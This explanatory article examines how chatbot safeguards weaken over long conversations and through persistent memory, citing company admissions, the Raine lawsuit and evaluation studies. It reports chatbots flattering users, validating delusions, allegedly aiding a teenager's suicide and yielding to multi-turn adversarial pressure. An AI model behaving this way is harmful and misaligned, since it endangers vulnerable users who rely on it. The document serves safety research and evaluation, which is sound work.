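# Repairing chatbot safeguards that weaken in long conversations and through persistent memory

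## What weakens in long chats and what developers admitted

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use large language models, which are neural networks that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and to steer people in crisis towards help. This training works best in short exchanges, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours at a time or return to it daily for months, and its safe behaviour can weaken over that time. Safeguard decay is this weakening as a conversation grows longer.

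A related problem comes from persistent memory, the information about a user that many chatbots store and use in later conversations. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it can also carry a false belief or a growing attachment to the chatbot from one conversation into the next.

Clinicians have started to see people harmed during long chatbot conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article in a mental-health journal, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Some users lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from other people without receiving a single reply that a reviewer would mark as unsafe.

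### How a chatbot builds a reply

The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply). Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model assembles one long text for the model to continue. That text normally opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and also includes any stored memories the product supplies, the earlier turns and the new message. All of it has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. A reply from turn 10 is therefore part of the input at turn 200, and most explanations of safeguard decay start from that fact.

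Safety training happens before a chatbot's conversations with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This training shapes the model's tendencies, which are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

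Those weights don't change during a chat. When a developer says that safety training "degrades" over a long conversation, this means the trained tendencies have less effect on the output as the same weights process a longer and odder input.

A classifier is a separate model that labels messages or conversations by risk, and the developer can block a reply based on its label. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for the model behind ChatGPT at the time, describes both training to make the model behave and classifiers to stop particular outputs that get through. A classifier that checks one message at a time is unaffected by a long history, but for the same reason it can miss a danger that only shows across fifty messages.

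The system prompt is the quickest of these parts to change and among the weakest. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to quickly correct a model's bad behavior. It began replacing the model on Monday, and the replacement took about a day. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts have a more limited effect on outputs than changes in training.

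### The admissions, from 2023 to 2025

Microsoft was the first developer to admit that its chatbot got worse in long chats. It published a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, in February 2023, about a week after opening a chat version of its Bing search engine to testers. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its "designed tone". It gave two reasons: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the user's tone.

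Microsoft played the problem down, saying it took a lot of prompting and that most people would never run into it. Days later it capped the length of sessions, and a second post in the series, *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat, put the share of conversations with 50 or more messages at about 1%. That figure is less reassuring if the people in those conversations are disproportionately lonely or unwell, and Microsoft's data could not show whether they were. Microsoft was also discussing tone, and made no statement about self-harm or any other safety rule.

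OpenAI first warned about this risk in the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, as a forecast. It said that a model which stores and "remembers" key details creates both a compelling product and "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". Developers now call this emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI had little evidence of it at that point. During early testing, it had noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It judged these instances benign and said the effect needed study over longer periods.

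On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear instead of what was true or good for them. By OpenAI's account, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and conceded that it had given too little thought to the way people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

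In the longer review that followed on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that user memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. People have sometimes overstated this admission, which supports the claim that memory can aggravate a bad case but not that switching memory on makes a chatbot more flattering to everyone.

According to the same review, standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

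OpenAI made the plainest statement in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT rightly refers a user to a crisis line the first time they talk of suicidal intent, but much later in a long exchange it could give a reply that breaks its safeguards.

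OpenAI's post concerned safety rather than tone, unlike Microsoft's, and located the weakness in the model's training. OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for safeguards to weaken, how often this happens or which models are worst. It also acknowledged that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

### The Raine case

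Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on the day it published that post, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The parents' law firm, Edelson PC, later filed an expanded version of the suit, the *First Amended Complaint*, which describes the chats in detail but presents only the parents' side.

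According to the lawyers, Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was writing to it about suicide by late autumn. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April. They also allege that nothing ever ended a conversation, and that the chatbot gave Raine practical help towards suicide and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning.

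One allegation shows how a safeguard can miss what a long history would reveal. On the last day, Raine uploaded an image whose meaning was unmistakable given months of earlier messages. The lawyers say the moderation system scored it at 0% for self-harm risk.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. The same week, OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context.

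OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but not that they weakened in Raine's or that any weakening led to his death. The 100 referrals don't show whether the safeguards held in his case, because the weakening OpenAI described begins with correct referrals. Knowing when the referrals came would help answer that. If they became less frequent over the months while the flagged messages multiplied, that would look like weakening. If they continued to the end alongside harmful replies, something else was wrong.

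In the complaint, Edelson PC also offers a rival explanation, arguing that the outcome resulted from written policy rather than a glitch. In May 2024, the lawyers say, OpenAI changed its published rules for model behaviour so that ChatGPT would stay in conversations about suicide and give people room to feel heard, instead of refusing outright as it had before. In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. If those rules produced the harmful replies, a three-turn chat could have gone wrong in much the same way, and no repair for long conversations would have helped. Both explanations could be partly right, but they describe different faults, which the complaint tends to treat as one.

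The lawyers' best-known figures are GPT-4o's scores on self-harm instructions, which were 100% in OpenAI's older test of single prompts and 73.5% on a newer set of multi-turn conversations. They take the gap as evidence that the safeguards fail over multiple turns. But OpenAI designed the newer set to be harder, and said in advance that scores on it should be lower. The 26.5-point gap mixes the effect of longer conversations with the effect of more difficult ones, and nobody can separate the two effects using those figures. A fair comparison would put the same request at different points in a conversation.

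The complaint also claims, with some overstatement, that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with one-off prompts. The GPT-4o card lists multi-turn conversations in three of the four rounds in which outside testers tried to provoke bad behaviour, though "multi-turn" can mean a few messages or hundreds. The lawyers' broader point, that testing did not resemble the way Raine used the product, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI has since added tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that use extended conversations with a simulated user.

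### Why safeguards might weaken

Explanations for the decay are easy to come by, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

The simplest explanation is that safety training uses short examples. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, argue that most safety training optimises a model against single harmful prompts, with feedback on isolated replies. A conversation of 300 messages would then be unlike anything in that training, and the model's learned refusals might not carry over. OpenAI's remark about "common, short exchanges" fits this explanation, as does a graph the company released in October 2025. As Morrin describes it, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version held steadier. If a developer can flatten the decline in two months by updating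 the model, the decline is not an unavoidable property of long text. That doesn't prove short training examples caused it, since an update can fix a problem without addressing its original cause.

The model's own earlier replies may also weaken its safeguards. A language model predicts a continuation that fits the text so far. If that text already contains a partial answer to a dangerous question, another partial answer fits better than a sudden refusal.

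Salmani and Lewis have some evidence that the accumulated history of a conversation affects how safely a model replies. They ran three openly available models through conversations of about 50 replies each. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, and a fixed classifier labelled every message. Over the conversation, the share of the simulated user's messages labelled safe generally rose, while the share of safe replies kept falling. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have brought safer replies.

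It is less clear which part of the conversation history weakens the safeguards. The researchers note that a message labeled "safe" can still advance the harmful goal indirectly. They also acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate a cause, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's replies all accumulate at once. One way to separate these factors would be to keep the user's messages fixed and replace the model's earlier replies.

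Dilution is a third possibility, and probably the one engineers consider first. A 1,000-word system prompt makes up half the input when the conversation is also 1,000 words long, but only 2% when the conversation reaches 49,000 words. The prompt's share of the input isn't a measure of its influence, but Salmani and Lewis cite earlier research showing that models use information unevenly across long inputs, and Morrin mentions "context rot", the general loss of performance as conversations lengthen. Microsoft's remark about a confused model also fits this explanation.

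Most of this evidence concerns ordinary tasks, so applying it to safety is an inference. Dilution also explains only the loss of information in the conversation's text, such as a user's early mention of suicide. It doesn't explain the weakening of a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training, because that tendency isn't part of the text. Losing the early mention may be more serious, because every later message then looks more innocent than it is.

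The last explanation is accumulated agreement with the user. It resembles the pull of earlier replies, but here the model builds on the user's claims. Each agreeable reply leaves a claim unchallenged, and the next reply builds on it. OpenAI gives the example of someone who, after two nights without sleep, says they are invincible and could drive 24 hours a day. ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with curiosity, which reinforces it. Refusal training helps little here because the person hasn't asked for anything the model could refuse.

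There is good evidence that training can push a model towards agreement. In its review of the April 2025 update, OpenAI judged that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified this shift, in combination with other changes. But that version of the model was more agreeable from the moment OpenAI released it. OpenAI did not report whether agreement grew from turn to turn within a conversation, and this explanation depends on such growth. Microsoft's observation about mirrored tone is consistent with the explanation, but it is only an observation.

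Real transcripts are hard to interpret because users also change over a long conversation. In the Raine complaint's figures, flagged messages rose roughly tenfold in four months, so the chatbot was handling much harder material in April than in December. Even a model whose safeguards had not weakened would probably have failed more often by then. So although real cases can show that harm occurs late in a conversation, a controlled test is needed to show that the model got worse.

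### One long chat or many chats

All four explanations concern text inside a single context window. A new chat starts without the earlier turns, so the decay they caused should end, but persistent memory carries over.

A chatbot's memory keeps what its designers built it to keep. OpenAI described the feature, as quoted by Edelson PC, as "picking up on details and preferences to tailor its responses to you". Memory designed this way can store a user's philosophy, a pet name and the statement that the chatbot is the only one who understands them, but it may store nothing useful about the same person having talked about suicide. A new chat would then draw on the user's attachment to the chatbot without the warning about their safety. In Raine's case, the lawyers allege that even though stored memory recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", the model was set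 up to assume innocent intent each time he came back.

OpenAI said in an August 2025 post that it was strengthening safeguards within long conversations. Separately, it was researching how a model could still respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another.

The problems caused by long conversations and persistent memory need different repairs, and a repair for one can make the other worse. Clearing a long conversation removes earlier replies that may be leading the model astray, but it also removes the evidence that the user was in danger an hour ago, and it doesn't change what memory has stored about the relationship. Deleting a false belief from memory protects the next chat, but does little for someone already 300 messages into a conversation that repeats the belief throughout.

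## Measuring how safety falls with conversation length

Before repairing safeguards that weaken in long conversations, a developer needs to know how quickly they weaken. The natural way to show this is to plot the safe-response rate against the turn number. The safe-response rate is the share of test replies, or of whole conversations, that graders judge to meet the safety policy. A flat line means the safeguards hold, and a falling line shows roughly where they start to weaken. The curve is hard to interpret because nearly everything else about a conversation also changes as it gets longer.

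### Building the test

A tester starts by choosing a risk, and a narrow choice makes grading easier. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source test that covers only suicide risk. That narrow scope let clinicians specify fairly precisely what a chatbot should do, such as asking a clarifying question when someone hints at suicide. A good score isn't evidence that a chatbot handles delusions or emotional reliance safely.

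Next, the tester writes profiles of the users. VERA-MH has 100 profiles. Clinicians made 30% of them high-risk, 30% medium-risk, 30% low-risk, and 10% free of risk as a control group. They assigned the other traits at random so that high risk doesn't always go with traits such as old age or money trouble.

A profile may also describe how the person's trouble develops. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of serious harm involving chatbots. They varied the people and circumstances to get 2,160 scenarios, then wrote user messages that followed clinical staging models, which describe how a condition progresses from early signs to crisis. An automated grader judged that 37% of the replies it rated made the user's situation worse.

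Staging makes conversations more lifelike but makes safety decay harder to measure, because the later turns are also harder to handle safely, as in the Raine case. Matched controls can help. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) pairs each conversation in which a distressed user has delusional beliefs with one in which the user has none, to isolate the effect of the delusions. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would send the same message after 2, 20 and 200 turns.

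Plotting safety against conversation length requires a grade for every turn. VERA-MH gives one set of ratings to a whole conversation of up to 30 turns, so it can catch a late failure but can't produce a curve. Testers who grade each turn must also decide how much of the conversation the grader sees. With the full history, a grader can recognise danger that builds slowly, as in the Raine case, where earlier messages made the meaning of an image unmistakable. But a disturbing history may also lead the grader to judge a harmless reply too harshly, which would make late turns look worse than they are. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues hid the history to keep the grades independent. Grading both ways and comparing the curves would be safer, though it takes more work.

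Because models choose their words partly at random, the tester also repeats each conversation with different random seeds, the numbers that start those random choices. Belli and colleagues recommend at least two conversations per profile. They put the cost of testing one provider's chatbot at about $220, which is too little to justify skipping this kind of test.

The last step is to plot the results. Many tests end a conversation at its first failure, so the later points on the curve come only from conversations that had not yet failed. This can make the curve look flatter than it should.

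### Single prompts, simulated chats, replays and real transcripts

Single-turn tests are easy to run and catch models that fail immediately, but they can't show whether safety declines over a conversation, and some are now too easy for strong models. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems, including three versions of GPT-5, on a published set of plainly dangerous requests and on a set of multi-turn attempts to extract self-harm information. All seven scored close to 100% on both sets, so adding a few turns doesn't necessarily make a test hard. Morrin points out that fixed prompts also stop being a fair test once developers train on them.

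In simulated chats, a second model plays the user. The tested model's own replies stay in the conversation, so an early mistake can lead to a later one, as it might in a real chat. Testers can run thousands of these chats without putting anyone at risk, but they can't easily isolate the cause of a decline in safety.

Prefilling, which tests a model by having it continue an existing conversation as though the earlier replies were its own, avoids part of that problem. Anthropic also uses it to test its Claude models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) applied it to chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. They cut the chats into windows of up to 20 messages and had a new model reply to each user message. They graded each reply, then discarded it and continued to the next user message in the original chat.

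Since the user's messages stay fixed, the researchers could vary how much earlier conversation the model saw. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is about the best evidence so far that length itself affects safety. The comparison is imperfect because windows from early in a chat don't have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two figures may cover a slightly different mix of cases.

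Moore and colleagues also checked whether the original chatbot's bad replies explained the effect. They estimated that another 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and cut discouragement of harm by about 4 points, even after allowing for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm. So a model copying its own past mistakes probably doesn't fully explain the effect, and length doesn't weaken every safeguard equally.

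A prefilled chat can't show whether the new model would ever have got into that conversation. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies in it, and a more careful model might have changed the subject 200 messages earlier. Comparisons with the original chatbot's replies also overstate the new model's improvement. When the researchers reran GPT-4o itself, it showed delusion-related behaviour in 50% of replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. They had picked those windows because they contained the behaviour, so almost any fresh attempt would look better.

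Only real transcripts show how people in trouble write. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, which a simulated user would be unlikely to invent. When the user later wrote only in the code, the product's safety classifier didn't react.

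In a random sample of 600 conversations, the audit's clinicians found six that involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that the failure rate across all conversations is probably below 0.5%. This is reassuring, but most conversations carry no such risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% among the people who need help. An auditor also cannot rerun a real person's conversation with one thing changed, so an audit of real transcripts can find failures but cannot isolate their cause.

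### How far and how fast safety falls

Salmani and Lewis's September 2026 experiment had the longest simulated conversations in these studies. Their persistent simulated user had one of two harmful goals: getting specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, or getting information about building weapons.

For short conversations, the researchers mapped every branch. The model wrote two versions of each reply, the simulated user wrote two answers to each version, and so on, giving 2,048 paths by the model's sixth reply. They repeated this with 10 seeds. Long conversations would have produced too many branches, so they instead followed 2,500 single paths for each combination of model and goal, up to the 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies that a safety classifier labelled safe.

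| Model | Goal | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happens early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe-response rate drops from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, then falls to about 30% over the next 45 replies. Under this kind of pressure, a 10-turn test would detect most of the decline, but a single-turn test would miss nearly all of it.

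The simulated user was hostile by design, neither goal involved self-harm, and one automated classifier did all the grading, so these numbers don't predict what happens to an ordinary distressed user. Salmani and Lewis present the result as a proof of concept and leave human grading for later work.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in conversations closer to those of a person seeking comfort. They paired each of 50 simulated patients with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3, and ran each of the 150 pairings for up to 20 rounds. A conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary set in advance for that patient. In one version, the patient followed a script that escalated slowly. In the other, a planning model used each reply to choose where the patient would push next.

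The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of the scripted conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. These rates are very high partly because even mild breaches counted. About half of the breaches were absolute reassurances such as "You will definitely be fine", which can reinforce an anxiety disorder but are much less serious than encouraging self-harm.

The timing of the first breach is more informative. On average it came at turn 9.21 with the scripts and turn 4.64 with adaptive pressure. If the number of turns caused the breaches, changing the patient's tactics shouldn't have halved the time. The scripts also opened with everyday subjects and left the hard material for later, so some of the delay reflects when the test got difficult. The study is better evidence that pressure weakens a chatbot's boundaries than that length does.

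A larger study in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), looked at how the curve changes with the kind of user. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They tested each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most 10 turns. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

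Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and this happened fastest for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier conversation, so alarming earlier messages can't have biased its later scores. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims received much less concerning replies. The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, barely above the minimum, while GPT-5 had the next lowest average at 3.02. All nine models are now old, but Sonnet 4.5's score suggests that rising concern over 10 turns is avoidable.

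The researchers call the pattern behind the rise a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop (VAIL), in which the chatbot responds in a way that would support most people but reinforces this user's problem. For example, repeated reassurance can keep a worry going in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Ten turns is short for a study of loops. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a reviewer points out that some users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. The reviewer also worried that some conversations had stopped early, after the simulated user got a harmful reply, when the chatbot might still have recovered. The researchers extended those conversations to the full 10 turns, and the average concern score rose by 5.4%. This answers the worry about early stopping, but the study didn't test what happens over hundreds of turns.

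### When the chatbot stops inviting conversation

All of these tests check whether a chatbot becomes too accommodating. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite failure. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per turn, in an order that varied between clients. The therapists marked whether each reply recognised the risk, showed empathy, pointed to help or invited the person to keep talking.

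The model invited more conversation in only 14% of replies, and did so less often as the disclosures mounted. By the seventh turn, an invitation was 16% as likely as on the first. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, and it expressed empathy nearly throughout. Someone reading those replies might well feel that the chatbot understood how serious things were and wanted to end the discussion.

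Judd and colleagues argue that this could feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help again. They cite evidence that asking directly about suicide doesn't put the idea into someone's head and may reduce suicidal thinking. But a chatbot that always asks for one more message could encourage emotional reliance, and clinicians disagree about how to balance these risks. The study also can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of increasing risk, because every turn added a new risk factor. It covers only one model.

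Testers often define "safe" too narrowly. If a grader only checks for harmful content, a model that gives a hotline number and then stops engaging gets a perfect score at every turn. A developer who trains a model to improve that score may replace harmful replies with withdrawal from the user. VERA-MH partly addresses this by grading whether the chatbot asks about the risk and stays supportive.

### Small risks over many turns

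Long conversations would contain more failures than short ones even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose every reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, regardless of whether earlier replies were safe. The chance that all *n* replies are safe is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% over 10 turns and 39% over 100.

The model in this example is exactly as safe at turn 100 as at turn 1. So a company that finds the most failures in its longest conversations would still need to show that the risk *per turn* goes up before concluding that its safeguards decay.

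Real failures aren't independent, so the true figure can be far below or above 39%. Risk is concentrated in certain conversations, which lowers the figure. If 95% of conversations carry no risk and the other 5% have a 10% chance of failure at each turn, the average is still 0.5% per turn, but only about 5% of conversations will have failed after 100 turns. Those will include nearly all of the vulnerable ones, most of which will probably have failed many times. Risk may also rise as the conversation goes on, which would raise the figure. If it climbs steadily from 0.5% at the first turn to 2% at the hundredth, about 72% of conversations will contain a failure. A single-turn test would measure the same 0.5% failure rate in both of these cases and in the independent one.

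There is also direct evidence that one bad reply leads to another. Weilnhammer and colleagues took 482 conversations and found the first seriously concerning reply in each. They continued every conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from a safer rewrite. Changing that single message lowered scores over the next five turns by about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale, a modest benefit that showed no clear sign of fading.

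The results from Cheng and colleagues show the same lack of independence. A constant, independent risk of 9.8% per turn would produce their 87.3% breach rate over 20 turns, with the first breach at about turn 7 on average. The first breach came later than that with scripted patients, as one would expect if pressure built up, and earlier with adaptive patients, probably because they found the weak spots quickly and the conversations that survived were harder to breach.

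A developer needs to measure the risk at each turn as well as the share of conversations with any failure, and to continue each test after the first failure. A model that recovers after one bad reply is much less dangerous than one that doesn't, even if both fail in the same share of conversations. Cheng and colleagues stopped at the first breach, so their data can't show whether a chatbot would have corrected itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a group of conversations in which concern rose and then fell.

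### Graders who disagree and users who don't exist

Every curve depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as safe, and experts disagree about that. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial of VERA-MH in which clinicians rated the same conversations inconsistently. The automated judge was more lenient than the clinicians. Its ratings matched theirs only 41% of the time on whether the chatbot had asked properly about suicide risk, and 60% of the time on the question where they agreed most.

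The team then replaced the broad ratings with a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. Agreement between trained clinicians reached 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automated judge agreed with the clinicians about as well. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked doctors for a vaguer score, from 1 to 10, for one exchange out of context. Two doctors scoring the same reply correlated at only 0.41, slightly below the 0.49 between a doctor and the automated judge. The judge did as well as another doctor would have, but that is a low standard because the doctors agreed so little with each other.

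Low agreement on isolated text is unsurprising. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that psychiatrists sometimes agree poorly even when diagnosing a patient they have met, and that clinical judgement predicts suicide only slightly better than chance.

For measuring decay, though, some disagreement between graders does little harm. A grader who is equally strict at every turn lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. But a grader whose strictness changes as the conversation gets longer or stranger can make safety appear to change when it hasn't, so testers should check agreement separately for early and late turns. They should also avoid using a model to grade itself, because Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judges scored replies from their own model as less concerning than other judges did.

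Simulated users can distort results by writing unlike real people. Early ones in VERA-MH wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, until the team changed their instructions. Newer ones are more convincing. Doctors recruited by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated 80% of simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. *SimAI* (2026) builds each simulated patient from a network of linked thoughts, emotions and behaviours, with different parts active at different turns. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and found them more authentic than those from rival methods.

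But the doctors saw only single exchanges, and it is easier to sound real for one message than to behave like a real person for 300. A simulated user also doesn't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or come to depend on the chatbot unless someone writes that into the profile. In real cases those changes may drive the conversation, so leaving them out could understate the decline. Instructing simulated users to provoke a failure, by contrast, probably makes the decline look steeper than it is for most people.

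VERA-MH and the *Nature Medicine* study test the underlying model directly and start every conversation from scratch. They leave out the product's safety features, which might catch some of these failures, and its persistent memory, which might cause others.

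## Retraining or replacing the model

Once tests show where safe behaviour weakens, a developer can try retraining the model. This changes the model's weights, so it affects every conversation, including those that no classifier flags. Retraining is slower than editing a system prompt and can unintentionally change other behaviour.

### From written policy to training

A grader can't reward a good reply until someone has defined one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document, sets out general rules for how its models should behave. For mental health, OpenAI adds more detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that these describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what desired and undesired replies look like. A specific rule such as "Don't affirm the user's belief that aircraft are stealing their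 thoughts" is much easier to grade against than "Be supportive," which is too vague.

The developer then needs examples. OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models. But experts are expensive, and no panel could write all the ways a 200-turn conversation might go, so developers also use synthetic examples.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude models were sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Pressure from the user seemed to matter, as the rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

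The researchers identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built invented relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers then tested the new models by prefilling them with real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic.

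The new models did better, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training because many other things changed between versions. Using Claude to grade Claude also risks the leniency that Weilnhammer and colleagues found.

Whether retraining fixes safeguard decay depends largely on how far into a conversation the training reaches. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy across whole conversations, found only 6% of the cited failures in the chatbot's first reply and around 60% in the last two. A developer who rewards only good opening replies would be training the chatbot where this problem rarely occurs.

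To reward a good reply at turn 80, the developer has to give the model 79 turns of history, sample several replies and grade them with that history in view. This takes more compute than training on single prompts because the model must process the whole history for each example. Some of the histories should contain bad replies, because a model trained only on histories of good replies is never rewarded for changing course after a bad one.

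Some direct evidence suggests that training on conversations helps. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) trained two small open models on 11,270 dialogues containing images, using a reward that took account of the turn. Attacks on the models succeeded over 10% less often, and helpfulness rose by at least 13%. Those tests involved people trying to extract harmful material, which is quite different from a lonely user sending the 80th message of the night. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results closer to that case, but neither said how long its training conversations were.

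### Safe completions

OpenAI also changed what it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company introduced with GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the request, then either comply fully or refuse. This worked on blatantly harmful requests, but wording could easily change the model's decision. OpenAI's older o3 model refused a question about igniting a fireworks compound when the user phrased it suspiciously, but answered it in full when the phrasing was neutral.

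Safe completion trains the model to judge the content of its reply rather than the user's intent. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something constructive.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. A judge model throws out unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. A long chat can't push a rule learned this way out of the input, as it can a system prompt, although the rule may still lose some of its effect.

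The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two graders score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A reply that declines, explains why and suggests someone to talk to might score 1 and 0.7, giving a reward of 0.7. Training therefore favours the third reply. In principle, this works against the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues saw. Yuan and colleagues count support for the user's well-being as a form of helpfulness, even when the model can't do what the user asked.

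Multiplying the scores also has a weakness. The safety score can take intermediate values, so a mildly unsafe reply that scores 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness earns more than the entirely safe reply in the example. According to DIGIT, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that GPT-5 often placed warnings right next to risky content, and called the safeguards a "token gesture". The reward formula could let through replies like these, but the finding doesn't establish that the formula was to blame.

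In OpenAI's own tests on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5's reasoning version, which was trained with safe completion, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Because these two models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the type of safety training. In that comparison, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and roughly matched refusal training on the rest, while giving more helpful replies. Human reviewers rated a third fewer of its replies as clearly unsafe.

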